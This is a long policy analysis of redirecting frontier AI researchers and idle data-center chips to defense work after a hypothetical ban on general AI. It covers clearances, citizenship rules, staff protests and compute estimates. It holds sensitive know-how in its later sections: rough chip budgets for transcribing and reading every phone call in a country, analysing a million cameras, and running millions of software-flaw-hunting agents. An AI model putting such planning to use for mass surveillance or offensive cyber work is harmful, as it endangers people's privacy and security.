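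The averages over all cases are the better guide for people from the labs, because applicants with many foreign contacts are likely to be among the slowest tenth. An employer paying an engineer $200,000 a year would spend about $133,000 on salary during a 243-day wait. A large contractor can afford this, especially if it has unclassified work for the engineer in the meantime.

DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the June quarter, according to the council's supplement. The main report's chart shows only 121,000 for that quarter, but it also shows an increase. Two causes were a jump from 9,000 to 27,000 in follow-up checks on people the government already monitors and a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

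Several thousand researchers would add little to the queue. If all of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies applied for Top Secret clearances, they would lengthen a queue of 152,000 by about 3%. Not all of them could apply, since many are foreigners working abroad. Defcros (2026) reports 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations, apparently for one year. At that rate, 5,000 would take about 13 days. Even if each took three times the usual effort, they would use less than six weeks of DCSA's Top Secret capacity. The queue grew by roughly 50,000 cases in the first half of 2026, and investigations still got faster.

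Each applicant's own wait is therefore a bigger obstacle than congestion. Agencies could also move a few hundred valuable people to the front of the queue, though everyone else would then wait longer.

### The citizenship rule

A 1995 executive order limits ordinary clearances to US citizens. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country, but green card holders do not qualify.

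The one exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which an agency can grant when a non-citizen has rare expertise that a project needs. It applies only to that project and covers only information classified Secret or below that the United States could release to the person's own country. It also excludes intelligence and communications security information, so cyber and surveillance programs would have little use for it. A British computer-vision specialist might get one for a drone project, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly could not, because the United States shares practically no classified information with China.

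Nationality can also restrict who may do some unclassified defense work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. The strictest rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technical data about weapons even when the data are unclassified. Permanent residents count as "US persons" under these rules and can work on such data without a license.

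| Status | Classified work | Unclassified weapons data under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Possible after vetting | Allowed |
| Permanent resident | Rare permits, up to Secret | Allowed |
| Visa holder from an allied country | Rare permits, up to Secret | Usually needs a license |
| Visa holder from China | Practically none | Government policy is to refuse a license |

A green card therefore makes a large difference for weapons work and very little for espionage.

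### How many lab staff are not citizens?

No frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its staff. Studies mostly measure where people were born or took their first degree, and neither determines who can hold a clearance. A researcher with a degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing may have been a US citizen for years, and an MIT graduate may be on a student visa.

The most careful recent work identifies researchers by where they were educated. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies and 40 are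 professors.

In the same sample, 31% of researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. The sample is seven years old and includes academics as well as company staff, so it only roughly represents the labs. The finding that most Chinese researchers stayed suggests that many have had time to get green cards, and some to become citizens.

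Other studies use birthplace, or combine it with place of education. Research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, puts the foreign-born share of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers at roughly 70%. Kraus also addresses citizenship directly, reporting that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. Labs hire heavily from these programs, so their younger researchers are probably less likely than their older ones to be eligible for a clearance.

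There is little newer evidence from the companies. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic named immigration policy as a risk in its filing to go public. The filing does not give the number of staff affected, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026). Business Today (2026) reports that certified applications for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. These quarterly counts show that both labs are hiring more foreigners, but not how many they employ.

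Meta received about 6,300 H-1B approvals company-wide in 2025. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that new hires in Meta's AI division often hear a joke that they need to know two languages, Meta's in-house programming language and Mandarin.

Any estimate has to include a guess about naturalization. Suppose that 70% of frontier researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and that between a quarter and half of this group are now citizens. Then 35% to 53% of all frontier researchers could not, as noncitizens, get an ordinary clearance. The higher end seems more likely. Immigrants must usually hold a green card for five years before becoming citizens, applicants born in China or India can wait years for the green card, and the labs' staff are young. Chinese citizens also lose their Chinese nationality if they naturalize,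 which deters some of them.

Perhaps 3,000 of the 5,000 researchers work in the United States, and the rest work for Chinese companies or in offices in cities such as London and Paris. On these assumptions, between 1,400 and 1,950 of the 3,000 could apply for a clearance. About 900 would be Americans who were born and educated in the United States. The other 500 to 1,050 would mostly be naturalized citizens, and many of them could face extra months of questions about family abroad.

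A ban might also push some foreign workers out of the country. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Civilian employers could sponsor these workers, but a contractor with only classified work could not use them.

### Official suspicion of foreign staff

Parts of the US government have treated the labs' employment of foreign nationals as a danger in itself. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that the company's employment of foreign nationals, including many from China, was a security risk. Anthropic cited its cleared personnel and its record of classified work in reply, according to a summary by Particle News.

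The argument would apply to every large American lab, since all of them recruit from the same pool. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own conduct, because DCSA had granted Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance after those 18 months of vetting. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August, the government was still relying on only one factor unique to Anthropic, a lack of "trust" that it tied to the company's public criticism. Still, Michael's declaration shows how a senior official might react to a proposal to bring several hundred foreign researchers into weapons work.

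In a second episode that went further, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order on June 30. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

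Both models were commercial products, yet the government shut foreign staff out of them overnight. A defense program that relied on non-citizens, even for unclassified work, would risk this happening again.

### Starting before the clearance, or without one

Citizens can often start work before the 243 days are up. About 80% of people going through federal vetting can start on a preliminary decision, based on a form that raises no concerns, fingerprints and a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. In the June quarter, these decisions took about 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones, a category that includes Secret clearances.

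The 80% figure is based on data from only about half of the agencies and covers all kinds of federal workers. Much of that quarter's rise in preliminary decisions came from the Department of Agriculture, which tripled its basic checks. Permission to enter the office also does not include permission to read secrets. DCSA can grant contractors' staff interim Secret or Top Secret clearances, but these often do not give access to the intelligence compartments where much of the cyber work happens. A quick decision requires a clean form, which someone with close relatives in China is unlikely to have. Preliminary decisions would therefore be most helpful for the 900 or so researchers who already had the easiest cases.

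A few people could move almost at once because they already have clearances. Transferring a cleared person to a new post within the Pentagon takes about two days. The labs have some cleared staff for their government contracts, and rival contractors would surely try to hire them first.

Much defense AI work is also unclassified. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified military data, including data too sensitive to publish. An engineer without a clearance can improve drone navigation with commercial cameras, write logistics software or speed up a transcription system. Permanent residents could do nearly all of this work, and visa holders could do the parts that export rules don't restrict.

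Companies can also split a job between cleared and uncleared staff, and the labs already do. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put models on classified networks. Yet the people who train those models do not need to enter the networks. According to the court's order, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, which tests it and decides whether to use it. Anthropic cannot change the model afterward or see what military users type; it can only respond to feedback and train a replacement.

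This split works better for general models than for weapons. A company can train a language model on public text and deliver it complete, but a target recognition model needs images that the military may have classified. Uncleared engineers could build the training software and test it on public images, then pass it to cleared colleagues who retrain the model on the real ones. If the retrained model mistakes a decoy for a tank, the uncleared engineers may not be allowed to see the image. They would have to work from their colleagues' description of the problem, which is slow and sometimes fails.

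The government has begun to lower the barrier a little. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs security agencies to form partnerships with AI companies that may include help with vetting staff. It also orders agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, and gives officials 120 days to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The memorandum sets no size for the reserve and does not promise its members clearances in advance. If the government cleared them before a ban, it could have several hundred people ready on the day their projects stopped, instead of eight months later.

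### British rules and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of the researchers American rules exclude could still do defense work for Britain. Applicants for British vetting also need a sponsor. The two main levels are Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material.

Residence matters more than citizenship for many British posts. Applicants normally must have lived in the UK for five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though officials can make exceptions. A French or Indian researcher who has been at DeepMind since 2020 could therefore qualify for some Secret-level work without a British passport. However, the Ministry of Defence can reserve some jobs for British nationals, and the intelligence agencies recruit only British citizens. These agencies include GCHQ,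 which handles cyber operations and intercepted communications. As in the United States, foreign researchers would find it easier to get into drone work than into hacking or surveillance.

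## Would AI researchers be willing to do defense work?

Some researchers who could get a security clearance would still turn the work down. Surveys suggest that more American AI professionals favor working with the Pentagon than oppose it, but support drops sharply when a project involves combat. In 2026, close to a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter against certain military uses of their models. Only a few employees resigned publicly, and both companies signed Pentagon contracts anyway.

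### What surveys found

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) is the most relevant survey, but also the smallest. It measured how AI professionals felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% neutral and just under a quarter negative.

Aiken and colleagues did the survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They used LinkedIn to find people who listed skills such as machine learning and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses, a rate of 4%. Leaving out the invitation's mention of national defense made no clear difference to the rate, which is weak evidence that the topic didn't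 affect who replied, but the people who replied could still differ from those who didn't.

The answers depended heavily on the project. In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one contract their employer might bid for. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, while 42% were willing to work on augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. But the groups were tiny. The 42% is 8 of 19 people, and even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Headsets are also a fairly mild example, and a contract for drones that pick their own targets would probably have attracted fewer people.

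When Aiken and colleagues asked for the best reason not to do defense work, 59% of respondents mentioned causing harm. The benefit they chose most often was interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources. Just over 40% said they would be more willing if a project was defensive. Among respondents who already felt positive about defense work, 40% said a growing foreign threat would make them more willing, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative.

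The survey also asked people what they would do if their employer bid for each contract. Across all the contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. For the battlefield contracts, avoiding the project was the most common choice. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common choices.

CSET later compared these results with a 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. The respondents were 1,178 software engineers who worked for large Silicon Valley companies or defense contractors, or had graduated from top computer science programs. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, including disaster relief, supply chains and shooting down unmanned weapons. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised,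 and many worried about AI that recommends lethal force to a human.

RAND's survey had a response rate of only 1.1%. RAND also asked about comfort, which is weaker than willingness to do the work. An engineer can be glad that the Army has defenses against drones and still not want to build them.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's contracts with the frontier labs. A much larger and more recent survey has little on the military. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses from 4,260 researchers worldwide who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. Asked how governments should change funding for different areas of AI, respondents clearly favored healthcare and education and showed "much weaker enthusiasm" for military AI. The question concerned public spending rather than their own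 willingness to do defense work, and 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organizations.

| Survey | Collected | Responses | Response rate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | March to May 2020 | 160 | 4% | Willingness to work on Pentagon AI projects |
| RAND | 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | Comfort with military uses of AI |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | Support for government funding, by area |

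None of these surveys focused on frontier labs, whose staff may be less willing to do defense work than the average AI professional. About half of Aiken and colleagues' respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and those people tended to feel more positive about defense work. Some respondents said concerns about the Pentagon had already affected where they chose to work. If people who dislike military work were drawn to labs with civilian missions, the labs now employ a disproportionate number of them.

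### Protests at Google and OpenAI

Google's staff have persuaded the company to give up a military project once before. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using computer vision, and gave Google an 18-month contract. In 2018 four thousand employees signed a petition against the contract, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Several people resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

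*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over Maven's drone footage work from Google. In 2018, some Microsoft employees also protested against their company's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing project, but Microsoft won the contract the next year. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons.

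The protests of 2026 began after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use its models for all lawful purposes. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," asking their own leaders to refuse too. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 in total, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

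The signers objected only to domestic mass surveillance and to killing without human oversight, so many of them might accept other defense work, such as finding flaws in military software or planning supply routes.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic," and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The backlash, which included staff dissent and a customer boycott, may have improved the terms but didn't stop the deal.

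More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They published their letter on April 27, 2026. At 4 p.m. that day, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

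| Protest in 2026 | Number of people |
|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided" letter, Google and OpenAI | Nearly 1,000 |
| Letter from Google AI staff to chief scientist Jeff Dean | More than 100 |
| Court brief supporting Anthropic, by OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff | More than 30, including Dean |
| Letter to Pichai against classified work, Google | More than 600, later about 1,000 |

The later count for the Pichai letter comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher, and many people probably signed more than one letter. Even with 1,000 signers, the Pichai letter had a quarter as many as the Maven petition, although Google's parent company has roughly doubled in size since 2018.

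Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why staff had less influence this time. Layoffs had weakened their position, and managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees once used to organize. The company could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. According to the DeepMind researcher, many colleagues had never heard of the deal because Google hadn't told them.

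DeepMind's British staff then tried to form a union, partly to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid in a vote open only to union members. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

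### Who left and who stayed

At least five people resigned publicly over these contracts in 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March. A Google director quit in June, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). The other three were researchers at Google DeepMind.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, spent months urging Google to accept stronger restrictions, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner describes making his case to Dean over lunch and then messaging the chief executive directly. He left after Google signed.

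Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had been working on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. She objected to Google's Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she tried to raise Nimbus in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. She used up her sick leave and vacation before formally resigning on October 20.

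Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak both for military uses of AI and for developing superintelligence safely.

The number of people who have publicly left Google, four, is less than 1% of the roughly 600 who signed the April letter. Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* reports that DeepMind has over 1,000 staff in London alone.

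The true number of departures is surely higher. A BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), describes other DeepMind staff who had left or were leaving, and one employee said that many people with strong feelings on the issue had already gone. Google's contracts with staff also barred them for life from criticizing the company, which would discourage anyone from explaining why they quit. A Google executive told British staff only in November that the company would not enforce this rule against former employees. But even if ten times as many people left over the military contracts, about 40 in all, most of the signers stayed.

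However, staying at Google is very different from working on weapons. Someone at DeepMind who improves the electrical grid can disapprove of the Pentagon deal and never work on it, since it covers models that Google has already built. Training target recognition models for a drone program would involve those same people much more directly, and more of them would probably refuse.

The protests suggest that people can object to a contract long before they leave. Kirsch waited about six months. Liguori told Breese that she had seen value in fighting from the inside until the mental toll became too great. Meanwhile, a large company can excuse objectors from military projects and give the work to others. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who left.

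### The physicists who refused to work on "Star Wars"

American physicists organized a much larger refusal in the 1980s. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a nuclear missile defense system that critics called "Star Wars." Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge against it. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds," in the wording published by the American Physical Society.

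By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to turn down SDI work, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included a majority of the physicists in 59 research departments, and several Nobel laureates. None of the 2026 letters asked signers for such a pledge.

The SDI office still received about 3,000 inquiries when it began recruiting academics in the spring of 1985. Physics Today reported that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed the pledge. SDI continued under that name until 1993. Congress often gave it less money than Reagan requested, perhaps partly because of the physicists' opposition, but there is little sign that the program ran short of staff.

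One explanation is that the people who signed were not the ones the program needed. Simon Worden, an SDI official, said that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering community had signed and that very little of the program's work was basic research. Worden had an interest in playing down the protest, but his point is plausible because building lasers and sensors takes far more engineers than theoretical physicists.

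Some signers also gave up very little. APS's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of the pledge's ethics, describes a new graduate student who already has other funding and had no plans to apply for SDI money. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge would have been close to a promise to resign. Opponents of SDI at these laboratories wrote a separate letter to Congress that did not ask anyone to refuse SDI work.

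Opposition also depended on how people saw the task. A physicist could oppose SDI as a weapon and still accept a grant to study lasers. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but members supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%.

Researchers' choices also depended on what other funding was available. At Argonne National Laboratory, funding for energy and environmental research was shrinking while funding for SDI and arms control grew, so a physicist there who wanted to keep working had a good reason to move toward the military projects. A ban on general AI would put AI lab researchers in a similar position, except that their old field would close much faster.

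### How a ban could change people's minds

Most of the people who answered these surveys or signed the letters had good jobs. A researcher who left Google in 2026 could look for work at another lab. After a strict ban, other labs would be laying people off too, and some researchers who refuse defense work now would accept it once their savings ran low.

But a ban would also make refusing defense work easier in one way. An employee who objects to a military contract today must either put up with it or resign and give up salary and stock. Someone who has already lost their job only has to ignore a recruiter. Most people stick with whatever requires no action, so unemployed researchers might be harder for a defense program to recruit than the low number of resignations over military contracts suggests.

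Labs that kept their staff and moved them to defense contracts would benefit from people's tendency to stay in their jobs, and perhaps from their trust. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, more than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted the US military. The disputes of 2026 have probably damaged employees' trust in Google and OpenAI, but researchers would still find it easier to accept a request from a manager they know than an offer from the Army.

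The reason for the ban could make people more or less willing to do defense work. A researcher who sees AI as dangerous might not want to help build weapons. Kirsch objected to both military AI and superintelligence because of a lack of oversight, and a ban would settle only his concern about superintelligence. Liguori objected to helping kill people, which a narrow system can do as well as a general one.

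Other objections apply mainly to general models. The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan there were "huge risks", partly because Google's models had not been trained or tested for military uses. Testing a narrow model for one task on one weapon would reduce some of that concern. If governments had also just declared narrow AI the safe kind, researchers might find it easier to tell themselves that the work was acceptable.

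The safety argument behind a ban may have little effect on most researchers' willingness to do defense work. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. About 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. Those worries apply directly to weapons and surveillance, and a ban on larger models would not remove them. The share worried about existential risk is probably higher at the frontier labs and may have risen since 2024, but many researchers would still hold the same views about military work after a ban.

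International events could matter more, because defense recruiters could appeal to patriotism and fear if a rival country stayed out of the ban or inspectors caught it cheating. The survey by Aiken and colleagues suggests that such appeals would mostly encourage people who were already sympathetic and do little to persuade opponents, though a defense program may not need to recruit opponents.

Suppose a strict ban idled all of the 1,400 to 1,950 frontier researchers in the United States who could apply for a clearance. If 42% of them were willing to do combat-related work, as in the headset experiment, defense programs could recruit about 590 to 820 people. If only one in ten were willing, they could recruit 140 to 195. For comparison, Tech Force had only about 500 engineers after eleven months.

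If only a small minority of researchers were willing to do defense work, hiring would be hardest at the top of the field. David Luan would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model. If one in ten of them were willing, that would leave fewer than 15, some of whom might not get a clearance. Dean's support for Anthropic and the 20 or more senior managers who signed the April letter suggest that reluctance is common among senior staff too. A program could therefore fill its engineering posts and still fail to get the few people it wanted most.

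Recruiting would probably be easiest for work that people see as protective, such as fixing software flaws or stopping incoming drones. Engineers who took those jobs would learn skills that also help with attacks, and some would later agree to do offensive work. Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would be much harder to staff, because lab employees have most clearly opposed those uses. Fewer people would want to work on drone programs than on cyber programs, though security clearances would be less of an obstacle.

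## How much of the idle computing could weapons, cyber and surveillance programs use?

Training narrow military models would use little of the computing that a ban idled. Running trained models around the clock on phone calls, camera footage and software code could use much more, depending mainly on how large a model an agency chose.

### Training narrow models

By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s would take 101 seconds, and would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models, in 2.8 hours.

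Those times are for chips running at top speed. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a third of top speed is a more reasonable guess. At that rate the site would take five minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP and 8.4 hours to reach 10^24.

Sites of roughly this size already exist. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That is about 1.1 million H100s.

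The 100,000-chip site has enough capacity to train most well-known narrow models in minutes or hours:

| Model | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at a third of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Flying a racing drone | Under 10^18 | Under 1 second |
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | 90 seconds |
| Segment Anything | Outlining objects in images | 8 × 10^21 | 4 minutes |
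| Whisper | Transcribing speech | About 10^22 | 5 minutes |
| GraphCast | Forecasting weather | 2 × 10^22 | 10 minutes |
| OpenAI Five | Playing the video game Dota 2 | 7 × 10^22 | 35 minutes |
| AlphaGo Zero | Playing Go | 3 × 10^23 | 2.5 hours |
| ESM3 | Designing proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 hours |
| Evo 2 | Modeling DNA | 2 × 10^24 | 17 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general model, for comparison) | Many | 4 × 10^24 | 34 hours |

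Most of these totals are estimated from the number of chips and the length of the run, and some could be off by a factor of three or more. The times only measure capacity, because nobody could spread a small network over 100,000 chips at once. A real site would run hundreds of these jobs side by side.

Armed forces rarely publish comparable figures. Swift, a drone-racing system from the University of Zurich, is probably the closest public analogue to a drone weapon's flight controller. It beat three human champions after training for 50 minutes on one desktop graphics card. In 2020, software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heron reported running about four billion simulations but gave no FLOP total.

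A project uses much more computing than its final training run, because engineers also make failed attempts, tune the model, and retrain it when an enemy changes its camouflage. Suppose a defense ministry ran 1,000 narrow projects a year, each with a final run of 10^22 FLOP and a total of 100 times that. Together, the projects would need 10^27 FLOP, about what the 100,000-chip site could supply in a year.

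Both assumptions are generous. GAO counted 685 AI projects at the Pentagon in 2021, and many of them surely didn't train a model that large. One site with less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity could probably train every narrow model the Pentagon wanted.

Some narrow models, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, are very large. An agency with decades of satellite images or radio intercepts might want a model of similar size, and it would need an exception from the draft's ceiling to train one. But ten training runs of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the site for less than four days.

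### Phone calls and cameras

A surveillance program needs computing every day. Here is a rough estimate for an agency that transcribes every phone call in a country of 100 million people and has a general model read each transcript once. Many countries' laws would forbid this, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit for phone calls than to a forecast.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
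| Collect the calls | 15 minutes of speech per person per day | 25 million hours a day |
| Transcribe them | A model like Whisper, using 10^11 FLOP per second of audio | 9 × 10^21 FLOP a day |
| Convert to tokens | 12,000 tokens per hour of speech | 300 billion tokens a day |
| Read them once | A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, with two operations for each | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day |

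Inference often runs chips further below their top speed than training does. At a tenth of top speed, transcription would occupy about 1,000 H100s and reading about 2,800, together less than 4% of the 100,000-chip site. Processing text messages, at 100 short messages per person per day, would take about 1,900 more.

The estimate depends heavily on how much reasoning the model does. If it wrote ten tokens of reasoning for every token it read, the reasoning alone would take at least another 28,000 H100s. An agency could avoid needing most of those chips by having a small model pick out the 1% of calls that looked interesting. Agencies have always had to filter what they collect, and they would probably do this even with plenty of chips, if only because their analysts could not read all the output. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated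 to AI, enough to write in a single day several times the text of all the books ever written.

Video analysis could use far more. A large object detector performs roughly 250 billion operations on each frame, so running it on one million cameras at five frames a second would require about 13,000 H100s. Using a large general model instead to describe one frame a second from each camera would require roughly 400,000 H100s, or four of the example sites.

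That second number is the best argument that surveillance could use nearly all the computing a ban freed. But an agency could easily avoid needing that much computing in data centers. Many cameras already have cheap chips that recognize faces and license plates, so only the matches have to travel to a data center. An agency that sent all its video to one distant site would have to carry several trillion bits a second.

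### Cyber agents and simulated combat

Cyber units could run large numbers of AI agents, each searching a different piece of software for flaws. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, generated about 14,800 tokens a second for its customers. At 50 tokens a second per agent, that server could support almost 300 agents, and 100,000 such chips could support 3.7 million. Larger models and long inputs would reduce these numbers sharply, but even a few hundred thousand agents would outnumber the Pentagon's whole cyber workforce.

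It is less clear whether searching for software flaws would provide enough work for the idle chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing would pay for about 5,700 H100s for a year, under 6% of the chips at the example site. A search ten times as large would find more flaws, but probably not ten times as many, because heavily audited software such as curl seems to have few left.

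Extra computing helps with attacks that succeed only some of the time, such as Mythos Preview's attacks on the Cooling Tower simulation. An agency could run thousands of attempts on a practice network, but on a real network each failure risks alerting the defenders.

Simulated combat is also limited by the ordinary processors that run the simulation. In 2018, OpenAI Five used 256 graphics chips for learning and 128,000 ordinary processor cores to run the game. A standard server with eight H100s has 112 such cores, so the 100,000-chip site would have about 1.4 million. That would be enough for about 11 projects like OpenAI Five, which would leave nearly all the H100s idle.

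Engineers can avoid this by running the simulation on the AI chips themselves, as many robotics researchers now do. Older military simulators run on ordinary processors, and rewriting them could take years. If a ministry did rewrite them, simulated combat would use far more AI chips than it does today.

A generous total would include 100,000 H100s for training narrow models, 32,000 for analyzing phone calls with reasoning, 13,000 for cameras and 57,000 for ten programs the size of Glasswing. That comes to about 200,000 H100s, or less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Defense programs would use much more only if they ran large general models on almost everything they collect.

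### Physics simulation

Weapons designers also use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, airflow around missiles and the behavior of armor. Many of the chips in AI data centers are bad at these simulations.

The difference is how many digits each number has. A neural network contains billions of parameters, and small errors in them mostly cancel out, so engineers can store each one in 16 bits (about three decimal digits), or even in 8 or 4. Chip designers use the saved space for more arithmetic units.

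A physics simulation repeats a calculation over millions of small time steps, each starting from the result of the last. Rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless, so these programs usually store each number in 64 bits, or about 16 digits. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but at most 67 trillion on 64-bit numbers.

Newer chips can be much worse at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's capacity for AI, by Cottier and Bye's measure, but performs only a little over one trillion 64-bit operations a second. A site with 40,000 B300s would count as 100,000 H100-equivalents but have around 3% of the 64-bit speed of El Capitan, the supercomputer the United States uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. A site with 100,000 actual H100s could in theory be faster than El Capitan.

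So a weapons laboratory would want the older chips. Programmers can also combine several low-precision operations into one precise result, or train a neural network to approximate a slow simulation. The second method suits AI chips well, but the laboratory would still need precise simulations to produce the training examples.

### Getting a commercial data center ready

A government would also have to make the idle chips usable. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency," the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that computing coming online. They give no figure for any country. The delay might be days for unclassified work at a site that already serves government customers.

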